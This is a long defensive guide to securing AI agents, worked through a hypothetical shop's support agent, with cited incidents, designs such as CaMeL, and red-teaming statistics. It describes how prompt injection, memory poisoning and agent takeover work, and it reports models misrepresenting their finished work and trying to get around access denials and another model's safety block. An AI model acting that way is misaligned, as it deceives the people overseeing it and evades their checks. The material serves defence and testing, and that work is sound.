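Keeping the gateway off the internet is necessary, but it would not have stopped attacks using CVE-2026-25253, another OpenClaw flaw. The flaw let a malicious web page obtain the user's access token and use it to take over the gateway. According to GitLab's advisory, this worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the victim's browser made the connection to the attacker. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reports that OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before its public disclosure in early February. Each OpenClaw user then had to install the new version, whereas Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for everyone at once.

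Ordinary weaknesses like these make up most of what researchers have reported about OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, of which only 11 (2.3%) concerned the text the model reads. In *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), failures of login and permission checks make up the largest category, at 35.3% of the weaknesses. Both studies count reported problems, not attacks, and a small category can still contain serious problems.

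The shop should look for a similar panel on its own server. Suppose the harness has a web page where engineers read logs, pause the agent and edit its standing instructions. Anyone who can open that page can rewrite the refund policy. An engineer can do a first check in a minute by trying to open the page from a phone that is not on the shop's network.

### Memory and other agents

A prompt injection normally lasts for one run of the agent, unless the injected text is saved to memory. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web page text, user commands and output from third-party skills in the same way, with no trust levels and no expiry date. In a February 2026 demonstration, the security company HiddenLayer exploited this with a malicious web page. The page planted instructions that OpenClaw then added to its future prompts, and the researchers could keep issuing commands from a remote server.

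*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within about ten days. The targets included an agent's memory and a browser agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click came from a person. The security company Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the browser could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking".

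In that demonstration, the agent accepted an order from another program as if its user had given it, so nobody had to deceive the model. The same mistake can occur between agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose outputs other agents trust. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. There is little sign of such attacks so far. Only one of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concerned communication between agents, though this may only mean that few people have connected their agents.

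Poisoned memory also makes an attack hard to trace. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis by the security company Forcepoint in which an agent remembers hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. By then the page may have changed or disappeared.

The support agent is exposed here because it writes notes about customers after reading their emails. Suppose a customer claims that head office has exempted her from sending photographs of damaged goods. The agent declines the refund but records the claim in its notes. A month later, the harness puts that note into the model's input next to the shop's records, where it looks more credible than it did in the email. The agent also writes to the customer database, so if the shop later adds a warehouse agent that reads it, that agent will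 receive a stranger's text as part of the shop's records.

### The platform that manages agents

Companies with many agents often build and run them on one platform, where staff write the instructions, connect the tools and set the permissions. Someone who can edit an agent there can use whatever access it has. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) describes a demonstration on Google's AI platform in which a single edit permission was enough to create a rogue agent, and one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

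A company's register might list 12 agents in a project, each with narrow permissions and a small blast radius. But if any one of them can take over the others, each has the blast radius of all 12 combined.

The Google finding is a demonstration, but attackers have used the same kind of route against ordinary software. The Salesloft intruder started in the company's GitHub account, where they could download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. According to SpecterOps, Salesloft also kept deployment secrets there, so whoever controlled the GitHub account could get into the cloud account too.

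Instead of an agent platform, the shop has a code repository, where its engineers keep the harness's code and the standing instructions, and an account with a hosting company, which they use to manage the server. A thief with either login could change what the agent does without sending it a message. Both belong in the components row of the shop's register entry, which currently lists neither.

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

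An operator with dozens of agents can use a test from the programmer Simon Willison, the "lethal trifecta", to decide quickly which ones deserve a full map. The three parts are access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a channel through which data can leave. An attacker can steal data from a system that has all three, and removing any one should prevent that kind of theft. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that had already worked on a dozen products.

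Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is broader. Under the rule, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it can process untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

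The support agent fails both tests. It reads email from strangers, opens customer records and sends replies, so it has all three parts of the trifecta. It also pays out money and edits the database, which gives it all three of Meta's properties, and nobody approves each step. The shop cannot remove the first property, since reading strangers' email is the agent's job. It can only limit the other two or have a person approve the agent's actions.

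Both tests leave gaps. The trifecta is designed to catch data theft, so it would miss a version of the support agent that could see no private information but might still pay fraudulent refunds. The Rule of Two would probably catch that agent, because a payment system is sensitive, but it would allow one that reads customers' emails and posts notices on the shop's public website. A stranger who tricked this second agent could announce a fake product recall in the shop's name.

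It can also be hard to tell whether a system can send data out. Copilot could do so by loading an image, but someone who applied the trifecta to it before 2025 might reasonably have concluded that it had no outward channel, since it could not send email and a filter removed outside links.

The Rule of Two can miss attacks that use memory because it counts properties within a single session. An agent could read a stranger's email on Monday, save a note, and use the note on Tuesday in a session with no new untrusted input. Each session has only two of the properties, but the attack has all three. Two agents that each pass the test can have the same problem if one reads what the other writes. The operator should treat saved notes and messages from other agents as untrusted unless it can show where their contents came from.

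The biggest gap is that both tests cover only attacks that trick the model. The Drift thief had valid tokens, the postmark-mcp developer had code inside the tool, and visitors to OpenClaw's open panels could give orders directly. An agent that passes both tests can still be compromised in any of these ways. The tests also give only yes-or-no answers, so they don't distinguish a $200 refund limit from a $200,000 one. Neither test covers harm that an agent causes without an attacker's involvement.

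These are reasons to use the tests to sort agents, not to approve them. An agent that fails needs a redesign or a strong justification, and one that passes still needs its attack surface mapped.

### Which attacks had victims, and where OWASP places them

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list groups cases by kind of failure rather than by where the attacker got in, as the six ways in do, so one case can fall under several entries.

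| Way in | Case | Evidence of victims | Closest OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the agent reads | EchoLeak | None known; researchers' demonstration on a live product | Agent Goal Hijack |
| Stored credentials | Salesloft Drift | Real attack; at least 700 organisations | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Tool servers and add-ons | postmark-mcp | Real attack; number of victims unknown | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
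| Gateways and control panels | OpenClaw | Tens of thousands of exposed copies; break-ins through them uncertain | Unexpected Code Execution; Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Memory and other agents | HiddenLayer's test; Claude for Chrome | Researchers' demonstrations | Memory and Context Poisoning; Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| Management platform | Google's AI platform | Researchers' demonstration | Identity and Privilege Abuse; Rogue Agents |

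The three entries missing from the table are Tool Misuse and Exploitation, Cascading Failures, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Tool Misuse and Exploitation applies when a fraudster gets the support agent to issue a refund, because the agent uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers people who approve something because the agent made it sound reasonable, which weakens the human approval that the Rule of Two relies on.

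OWASP's list has no separate entry for an open control panel. However, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), OWASP's security assessments found that newly deployed agents frequently have exposed management ports and processes with more privileges than they need.

In the two cases with clear victims, Drift and postmark-mcp, the attacker did not have to fool a model. MITRE's ratings for OpenClaw show a similar pattern. It labels prompt injection "demonstrated" but gives its stronger label, "realized", to compromised AI software in the supply chain and to data theft through an agent's tools.

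The six cases are well-known examples rather than a sample, so they are thin evidence of how often each attack happens. A company whose agent has leaked data in reply to an email may never notice, or may say nothing. But the cases do suggest that the shop should first secure its keys, add-ons and control page, where the attacks are proven and the remedies are familiar. It should still assume that someone will eventually attack the agent successfully by email.

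### The support agent's map

In the finished map, each entry point's trust level is how far the shop can rely on what comes through it. The mailbox and the memory notes need the most attention because they have low trust levels and access to every tool.

| Entry point | Trust level | Permission behind it | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | None: anyone can write to it | All four tools, through the model | Customer records sent to a stranger; repeated refunds of up to $200 with no daily limit |
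| Order notes and other text that customers enter | None, though it arrives from the shop's own systems | All four tools, through the model | Same as the mailbox |
| Email attachments | None | The library that opens them runs on the shop's server | Attacker runs commands on the server and takes all four keys |
| Memory notes | Low: partly based on customers' emails | All four tools, in every later run for that customer | False permission for refunds that lasts for months |
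| Customer database entries written by the agent | Low, though other software treats them as the shop's own records | Whatever the programs that read them can do | Planted text reaches another agent |
| Payment company's tool server | Medium: known supplier under contract | Refunds; its descriptions and results also reach the model | A changed function or description redirects money |
| Libraries inside the harness | Medium: outside maintainers | Everything on the server | A malicious update copies email or steals keys |
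| Stored credentials | High, until someone steals them | Direct access to the mailbox, orders, database and payments | Every customer record copied in minutes |
| Harness's control page | High: engineers only | Standing instructions, logs and the pause button | Attacker rewrites the refund policy |
| Code repository and hosting account | High: engineers only | The harness itself and all four keys | Attacker replaces the agent with a modified copy |
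| AI company's model service | High: known supplier under contract | Receives all input and chooses every tool call | Customers' emails leak, or a changed model behaves differently with every tool |

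## Limiting what an agent can reach

The shop can't stop strangers from writing to the support agent, but it can reduce what a successful attacker gains.

To get the agent's first prototype working quickly, an engineer might give it the administrator key that the website and the accounting software already use. Anyone who stole that key, or tricked the agent into misusing it, could export the customer database, delete orders and change the bank account that receives the shop's takings.

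### A separate identity and narrower permissions

The first step is to give the agent an identity that no person or other program uses. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that each agent have its own keys or certificates, and that systems refuse any agent or key that is missing from a trusted registry. The shop applies this to the four credentials in its register, so it can now tell the agent's actions from the website's and cancel the agent's access without breaking anything else. But an attacker who controls the agent can still read every customer record, email anyone in the shop's name and issue one $200 refund after another.

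Next, the shop can narrow the permissions for each tool. The order key becomes read-only. The database key can read names, addresses and order histories, but can write only to a notes field. The mailbox key can read and reply, but can't delete messages or set up forwarding. The payment key can return money only to the card that paid for the order. An attacker can no longer redirect refunds or delete the email that started the attack, but can still look up any customer.

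Limiting which individual records the agent can read closes most of that gap. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The support agent likewise needs only one customer's records at a time. The harness can take the order number from the email, check that the sender's address matches the order, and open only that customer's records for the rest of the run. Ordinary code has to do this, because an attacker could manipulate the model into skipping it. Someone who forges a customer's address gains little, since the reply goes to the real customer. Someone who has broken into the customer's mailbox can still read their details, and a dishonest customer can still lie about their own order.

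This works because the support agent's job is narrow. In its February 2026 concept paper, NCCoE asks how to set least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". One answer is to start with too little access, log every refusal and add a permission only when a genuine request needs it. The support agent would probably need few new permissions after the first few weeks. A research or programming agent would run into refusals much more often, and its users would press for broad access.

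### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges gets a program with high privileges to act for them, can also arise inside a company. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the system checks only the agent's permissions, so the agent deletes them.

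One remedy is to have the agent act with the permissions of the person asking, which is called delegation or acting "on behalf of" a user. The patching agent then couldn't delete the logs, because the insider can't. The shop's customer would sign in through a link, and the shop would issue a token that gives access only to her orders. Signing in is stronger evidence of who she is than the address on an email.

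Delegation does not help when the person asking has broad access and the attack comes from someone else. If the head of support asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, an attacker can use a malicious email to try to make the assistant use anything she has access to, much as in EchoLeak. Some jobs, such as a nightly search for late parcels, also run without anyone asking, so the agent needs its own permissions.

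An agent should also not log in as the user it acts for, because that would hide which of them took an action. A delegated token should identify both the user and the agent, and the shop should allow an action only if both have permission for it. The support agent can issue refunds, but the shop should refuse one on somebody else's order because the customer has no permission over that order. The shop should also keep the agent from opening the customer's full payment history, which she may be entitled to see but the agent does not need.

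In its concept paper, NCCoE treats much of this as unsettled. It asks how to handle delegation, how to tie an agent's identity to a person's when they approve an action, and how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. NCCoE proposes to build on existing standards. OAuth issues limited access tokens and already handles authorisation in MCP, SPIFFE gives running programs a cryptographic identity, and SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts. The proposed project would start with agents used inside companies, so guidance for agents that deal with the public may come later.

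### Access that expires, and a check before each action

Even a key with narrow permissions is useful to a thief if it works for years. NIST points out that an ordinary API key or access token does not prove who is using it, so anyone with a copy can use it. The shop can replace its permanent database key with tokens that a separate authorisation service issues when an email arrives, each valid for one customer and for ten minutes.

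The ten-minute limit alone does not prevent bulk copying. The intruder in the Salesloft Drift breach copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so a ten-minute token for the whole database would have lasted long enough. Limiting the token to one customer prevents bulk copying, and expiry stops a thief from using a stolen token later. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret held by the legitimate program, so a copied token is useless without that secret.

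An attacker who controls the shop's server can still request new tokens, because the harness must be able to prove it is entitled to them. Short-lived tokens also do nothing against prompt injection, since the agent itself uses a valid token on the attacker's behalf.

A fresh check before each action does help there. ASD's ACSC and its partners want a central service to verify identity and permission for every request, rather than rely on a decision made at start-up. Before a refund, that service could confirm that the order belongs to this customer, that the parcel arrived, that nobody has refunded it already, that the amount does not exceed the price, and that the day's refunds are below $1,000. A planted memory note about a special exemption has no effect on these checks, because the service never reads it.

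The attacker can still lie about anything that the shop's records don't contain. If a customer claims that an intact kettle arrived cracked, every check passes. The checks also do little to prevent leaks in email text. They can confirm that the agent may reply to this customer, but they can't easily detect whether the reply contains something she should not see.

### A sandbox and a short list of destinations

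These limits work only if the attacker goes through the agent's tools. A malicious attachment that runs commands on the server could bypass the harness. The shop could open attachments in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can see and change only what the operator has allowed. The sandbox would contain no keys, have no network connection and return only the extracted text. An attacker who exploited a bug in the attachment library would then control an almost empty environment. They could still return any text they liked, so the model should treat that text like any other email from a stranger.

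The harness can run in its own sandbox, with the keys in a separate program that attaches them to approved calls. Its server needs to reach only the AI company, the email provider, the payment company and the shop's own systems. A firewall can block all other connections, so that malicious code can't upload data to the attacker's server or download more tools.

Data can still leave through a permitted destination, as it did in the EchoLeak and postmark-mcp cases. An email with an added blind copy looks to a firewall like a normal connection to the email provider. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend a second kind of filter that limits which accounts an agent may contact. The shop could let the agent email only the address on the order, with no copies. A program outside the harness should enforce this, because a malicious library inside the harness could skip the check.

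### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Current products often lack these limits. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents, mostly with the recommended default settings. The attacker was either someone who could message the agent or the author of a skill the agent had installed. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Five of the 16 attacks tested the sandbox, for example by trying to read stored credentials or rewrite the agent's own code.

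| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Sandbox attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | General-purpose; no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Rebuilt with security as a main goal | 7 of the 12 that applied | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | Very small codebase; sandbox switched on | 7 of the 15 that applied | 0 of 5 |

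Sandboxes helped, but they did not separate one user from another. On all four agents, an attacker could get a secret that another user had told the agent and could make the agent send an unwanted message to a third person. Both attacks would be serious in a support agent, which thousands of customers share. Only NemoClaw blocked visits to arbitrary web addresses, but it still sent the unwanted message.

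Most of the tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers switched OpenClaw to the stronger GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked without changes. This suggests that the choice of model can make quite a large difference, although the researchers conclude that it makes little difference to many of the attacks. On IronClaw, six of the seven successful attacks still worked with GPT-5.5. The researchers also didn't modify most of the failed attacks, to save money, and a simple prompt injection was enough to overcome one refusal by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusals are therefore not a dependable substitute for a sandbox. The versions tested date from spring 2026, so some of these weaknesses may no longer exist.

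### Human approval and approval fatigue

The last step is to have a person approve actions that are costly or hard to undo. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. They suggest sorting actions by impact, likelihood of error and reversibility. The shop might arrive at these rules:

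| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reply to the address on the order | Automatic |
| Refund of up to $50 that passes every check | Automatic, within the daily total of $1,000 |
| Refund of between $50 and $200 | A support worker approves it |
| Change of a customer's email address | Sent to staff, who confirm it through the old address |
| Deleting records or refunding to a different card | No permission |

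An attacker can still claim many refunds of $49, or deceive the support worker. Deceiving the worker is easier if they see only the agent's summary, because a prompt injection may have shaped it. The worker should also see the customer's photograph and the order record.

Approval can also fail without deception. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. It compares this to attacks that flood people with login prompts until they approve one. NIST describes the login problem as well documented but offers no measurements for agents, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Pirch and colleagues expect a similar problem with agents because smartphone users tend to grant apps more access than the apps need.

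The analogy is reasonable, but a flood of login prompts is unusual and might make someone suspicious, whereas an agent's requests arrive during normal work and nearly all of them are genuine. If a support worker approves 100 refunds a day and one in 500 is fraudulent, she sees about one bad request a week and is unlikely to read every request closely.

The shop should treat missed frauds as a fault in the process. It can raise the threshold above which requests need approval, so that fewer reach the person approving them, and it can check her accuracy by occasionally inserting a request she should reject. If she approves most of these, the approval step provides little protection.

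NIST mentions another option, an approved "flight plan", which a person could review once instead of approving every step. It also warns that an agent can ask people for passwords through the channel it uses for questions, so staff should never type credentials there.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the planner

A flight plan has a further advantage if the agent makes it before reading anything from a stranger, because the stranger then has no influence over the plan. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues published in 2025, enforces this in software. It builds on a proposal by Simon Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

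1. The planning model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores each tool's results in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter passes that text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an order number.
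4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL relies on the user's request being trustworthy, but the support agent's requests come from strangers. The shop would have to supply the trusted request itself, such as "handle a complaint about damaged goods". The resulting program would extract the order number and the complaint, look up the order, apply the refund rules, return the money to the original card and write to the address on the order. If the kettle email also contained a request for a list of all customers, that request would have no effect, because no step in the program produces such a list.

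The sender can still influence the values. They can name the wrong order or invent the damage to get a refund that the program already provides for. The policies limit some of this, for instance by blocking the program from sending one customer's details to another.

A vague trusted request, such as "Do what the customer asks", would undo much of the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the security policies off, the planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, and the injection succeeded.

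### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested it with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinating agent delegated work to four specialists. Applying CaMeL to every agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the program could no longer be changed when a tool's result showed that the task needed another step. By contrast, they describe the loss of completed tasks in CaMeL's original evaluation as "comparatively modest".

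CaMeL reduces task completion much more for weaker models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small, on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Without attacks, the models completed 59.4% of tasks when undefended and 24.9% with CaMeL. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. CaMeL also used more than three times as much text per task, making it more expensive to run. But it reduced successful attacks from 2,322 to 20, out of 13,935 attempts.

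*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for CaMeL, with no successful attacks in 629 attempts and 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed. Both this paper and *CapLite* propose rival designs, so the researchers had less reason to get the best performance out of CaMeL. But CapLite itself blocked every attack and completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, so the trade-off is not unique to CaMeL.

The security policies account for part of the drop in task completion. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had policies off, so their figures probably understate how much the full design reduces task completion.

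Running CaMeL on each agent does not fully protect a group of agents. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an attacker planted instructions in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent obtained a summary of the data without acting on those instructions. It then pasted the summary into a request to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

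In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL but without their fix, and none with the fix. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, though the researchers caution that stronger ones might. They also acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted when it depends on untrusted data.

CaMeL's policies also cover only one tool call at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. The shop could use this check to require an entry in the customer's record after every refund. A program that omitted the entry would be rejected before any money moved.

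The support agent may not need a planning model. Most of its emails are about a few subjects, such as damaged goods and late parcels, so the shop's engineers could write and test one fixed program for each subject. A model would still read the emails and draft the replies, but it would no longer choose the actions. Unusual emails would go to a support worker, so the shop would save less staff time than it had hoped.

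## Testing an agent before release and after each change

The shop should test the support agent before release, whether a model or a fixed program chooses its actions, to find out if the agent does its job and if the limits around it hold. It can test a copy with the same model version, standing instructions, tools and permissions as the real agent, but with invented customers and a practice payment account, so no money moves. The test needs ordinary emails, hostile text at every entry point and a direct check of the permission system. The shop should write down a pass mark before anyone sees a result.

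### Ordinary emails

The shop could take 200 old support emails, change the names, and have two experienced support workers agree on the right action for each. Some should call for a refund, some for a question and some for a polite refusal. The shop should run each email through the agent three times, because the agent can respond differently to the same input.

Whoever scores the runs should check the payment account and the database rather than the agent's messages to the customer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, such as claims to have finished something the model had not done. In that test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

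The ordinary emails in the test also show whether an agent refuses everything. Such an agent would pass the rest of the test but be useless to the shop.

### Hostile text at each entry point

The attack map shows five routes by which an outsider's text can reach the support agent's model: emails, order notes, attachments, memory notes, and the payment company's tool descriptions and results. Each route needs its own test attacks, such as a delivery note that tells the agent to include another customer's address in its next reply.

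A good test result in one environment is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

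Published collections of attacks are a useful start, but they rarely match an operator's own risks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the AgentDojo tasks. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in them and adding three attacker goals: running a downloaded program, exporting a user's files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent often carried out all three. The shop would have to write its own attacks involving refunds and customer records.

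For each attack, the scorer should record separately whether the model tried to follow the planted instruction and whether the action went through. If the model tries to email a customer's address to a stranger and the harness blocks the message, the harness's limits worked even though the model didn't resist the attack. The shop needs both results because a later change could weaken either the model's resistance or the limits.

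Testers should also report results for each attack goal, not just an overall average. CAISI tested five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for some goals were well above that and others well below. Running a malicious script had both a high success rate and severe consequences.

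### Checking the permission system without the model

If a tester emails the support agent to demand a $500 refund and the agent declines, the test hasn't checked the payment limit, because the model never called the refund tool. A better-written email might cause the model to call it.

An engineer should therefore leave the model out and send forbidden requests straight to the tools, using the agent's own credentials. For the support agent, these would include:

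- a refund of $200.01, and one of $60 without a support worker's approval
- a refund to a different card, and a second refund on the same order
- a look at another customer's record while handling this customer's email
- the deletion of a record
- an email to an address that is not on the order

To test the daily limit of $1,000, the engineer should send twenty-one refund requests of $50 each. The first twenty reach the limit, so the last should fail. The engineer should also send two refund requests for the same order at the same instant, because the system may approve both if it checks the records before recording either refund. This test needs many repeats because the result depends on timing. One attempt is usually enough for the other requests, since ordinary code gives the same answer each time.

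With the model back in place, the shop can test how the agent responds to a refusal. OpenAI did this by starting workplace tasks just after the model had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In a second test, another model had blocked a command as unsafe. Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something similar, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran both tests without its usual safeguards, and the first mainly covered low-stakes situations.

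The support agent might respond to a refused $80 refund by trying two refunds of $40. The rule against a second refund on the same order should stop this, and the test should confirm that it does.

### Two studies of hijacking

Testing only against fixed attacks can make an agent look far safer than it is. CAISI's 2025 study tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack worked against it 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute then used some of AgentDojo's office tasks to develop new attacks for this model. On office tasks they had set aside, the strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and messaging environments, which the team had not used to develop them.

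That model is long out of date, so the 81% figure is only a historical result. The red team's method still matters because an attacker who cares about one target will use it too.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

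*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include clumsy attempts as well as clever ones, so a skilled attacker could expect to do better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan competition, just over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on 22 models succeeded, or about 3%. But when a benchmark was built from that data, the success rate was close to 100% against every agent tested.

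CAISI found from the 13-model competition that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack, so the shop can't assume that the most expensive model is the safest. Attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. If the shop has time for only a few dozen borrowed attacks, it should choose ones that have beaten resistant models.

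### Rates for models released in 2026

Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and developers now publish their scores on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, and OpenAI uses 1,810 attacks from the same period. Each score is the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Published by |
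|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Both developers' newer models did better than their predecessors, and the improvement looks real. Comparisons between the two companies are less reliable, because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while the Claude models had general blocking filters but no protection specific to prompt injection. Anthropic also warns that models which took part in the competitions usually score worse, because people wrote many of the attacks for those models, and it reports results only for models that were not targets.

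The scores also depend on the version of the test. The Decoder reported hijacking rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 on an earlier set of attacks. Both figures had more than doubled by September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. The harder test probably explains most of the rise. A supplier that quotes a hijacking rate should say which attacks it used and how many attempts it allowed.

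The attack success rate was even lower in OpenAI's internal tests, where 0.21% of indirect injections from the company's automated attacker succeeded against Astra, down from 3.77% against Sol. But OpenAI also used that kind of attacker to train Astra, so Gray Swan's figure is probably a better guide to how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks.

Even the Gray Swan benchmark replays attacks that people wrote earlier, mostly against other models. It can't show what would happen if someone spent a week attacking only Fable 5.1. It also doesn't test the shop's agent, which has its own tools and instructions. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved operating a computer through its screen, which is mildly reassuring for the shop because its support agent never does this.

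### A 1% chance, repeated 100 times

An attacker can email the support agent as often as they like, at almost no cost. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the success rate is 0.1% per attempt, it takes about 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63%.

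Repeating similar attacks usually achieves less than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model worked 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% within ten and 99% within 100. This is probably because some attacks almost never work in some scenarios, so repeating them adds little. CAISI saw the same pattern when it tried each of its five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but a 57% chance on every attempt would have made success almost certain.

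An attacker who adapts, however, raises the figure. They read the agent's reply, work out why the attempt failed and change the wording, so the fiftieth attempt is better than the first. The jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's study shows how much this can help an attacker. Once an attack works, the attacker can also reuse or share it, so the chance of success on the next attempt is no longer 1%.

The formula can thus be wrong in either direction. It is good enough to show that a small rate is not safe when anybody can keep trying, but the shop should not use it to predict when a break-in will happen. The shop can also make it harder for attackers to adapt by limiting how many emails the agent handles from one sender and by not having the agent say which check a request failed.

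### Writing the pass mark

Testing can never show that a model's hijacking rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent trials would still produce no hijackings about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). So if no hijacking succeeds in 300 trials, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this upper limit, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials with no hijackings.

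The same rule can be applied to published tests in which no attack succeeded. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%. Any limit calculated this way applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

The shop might settle on these marks:

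| Part of the test | Trials | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emails | 200 emails, three runs each | Right action in at least 95% of runs |
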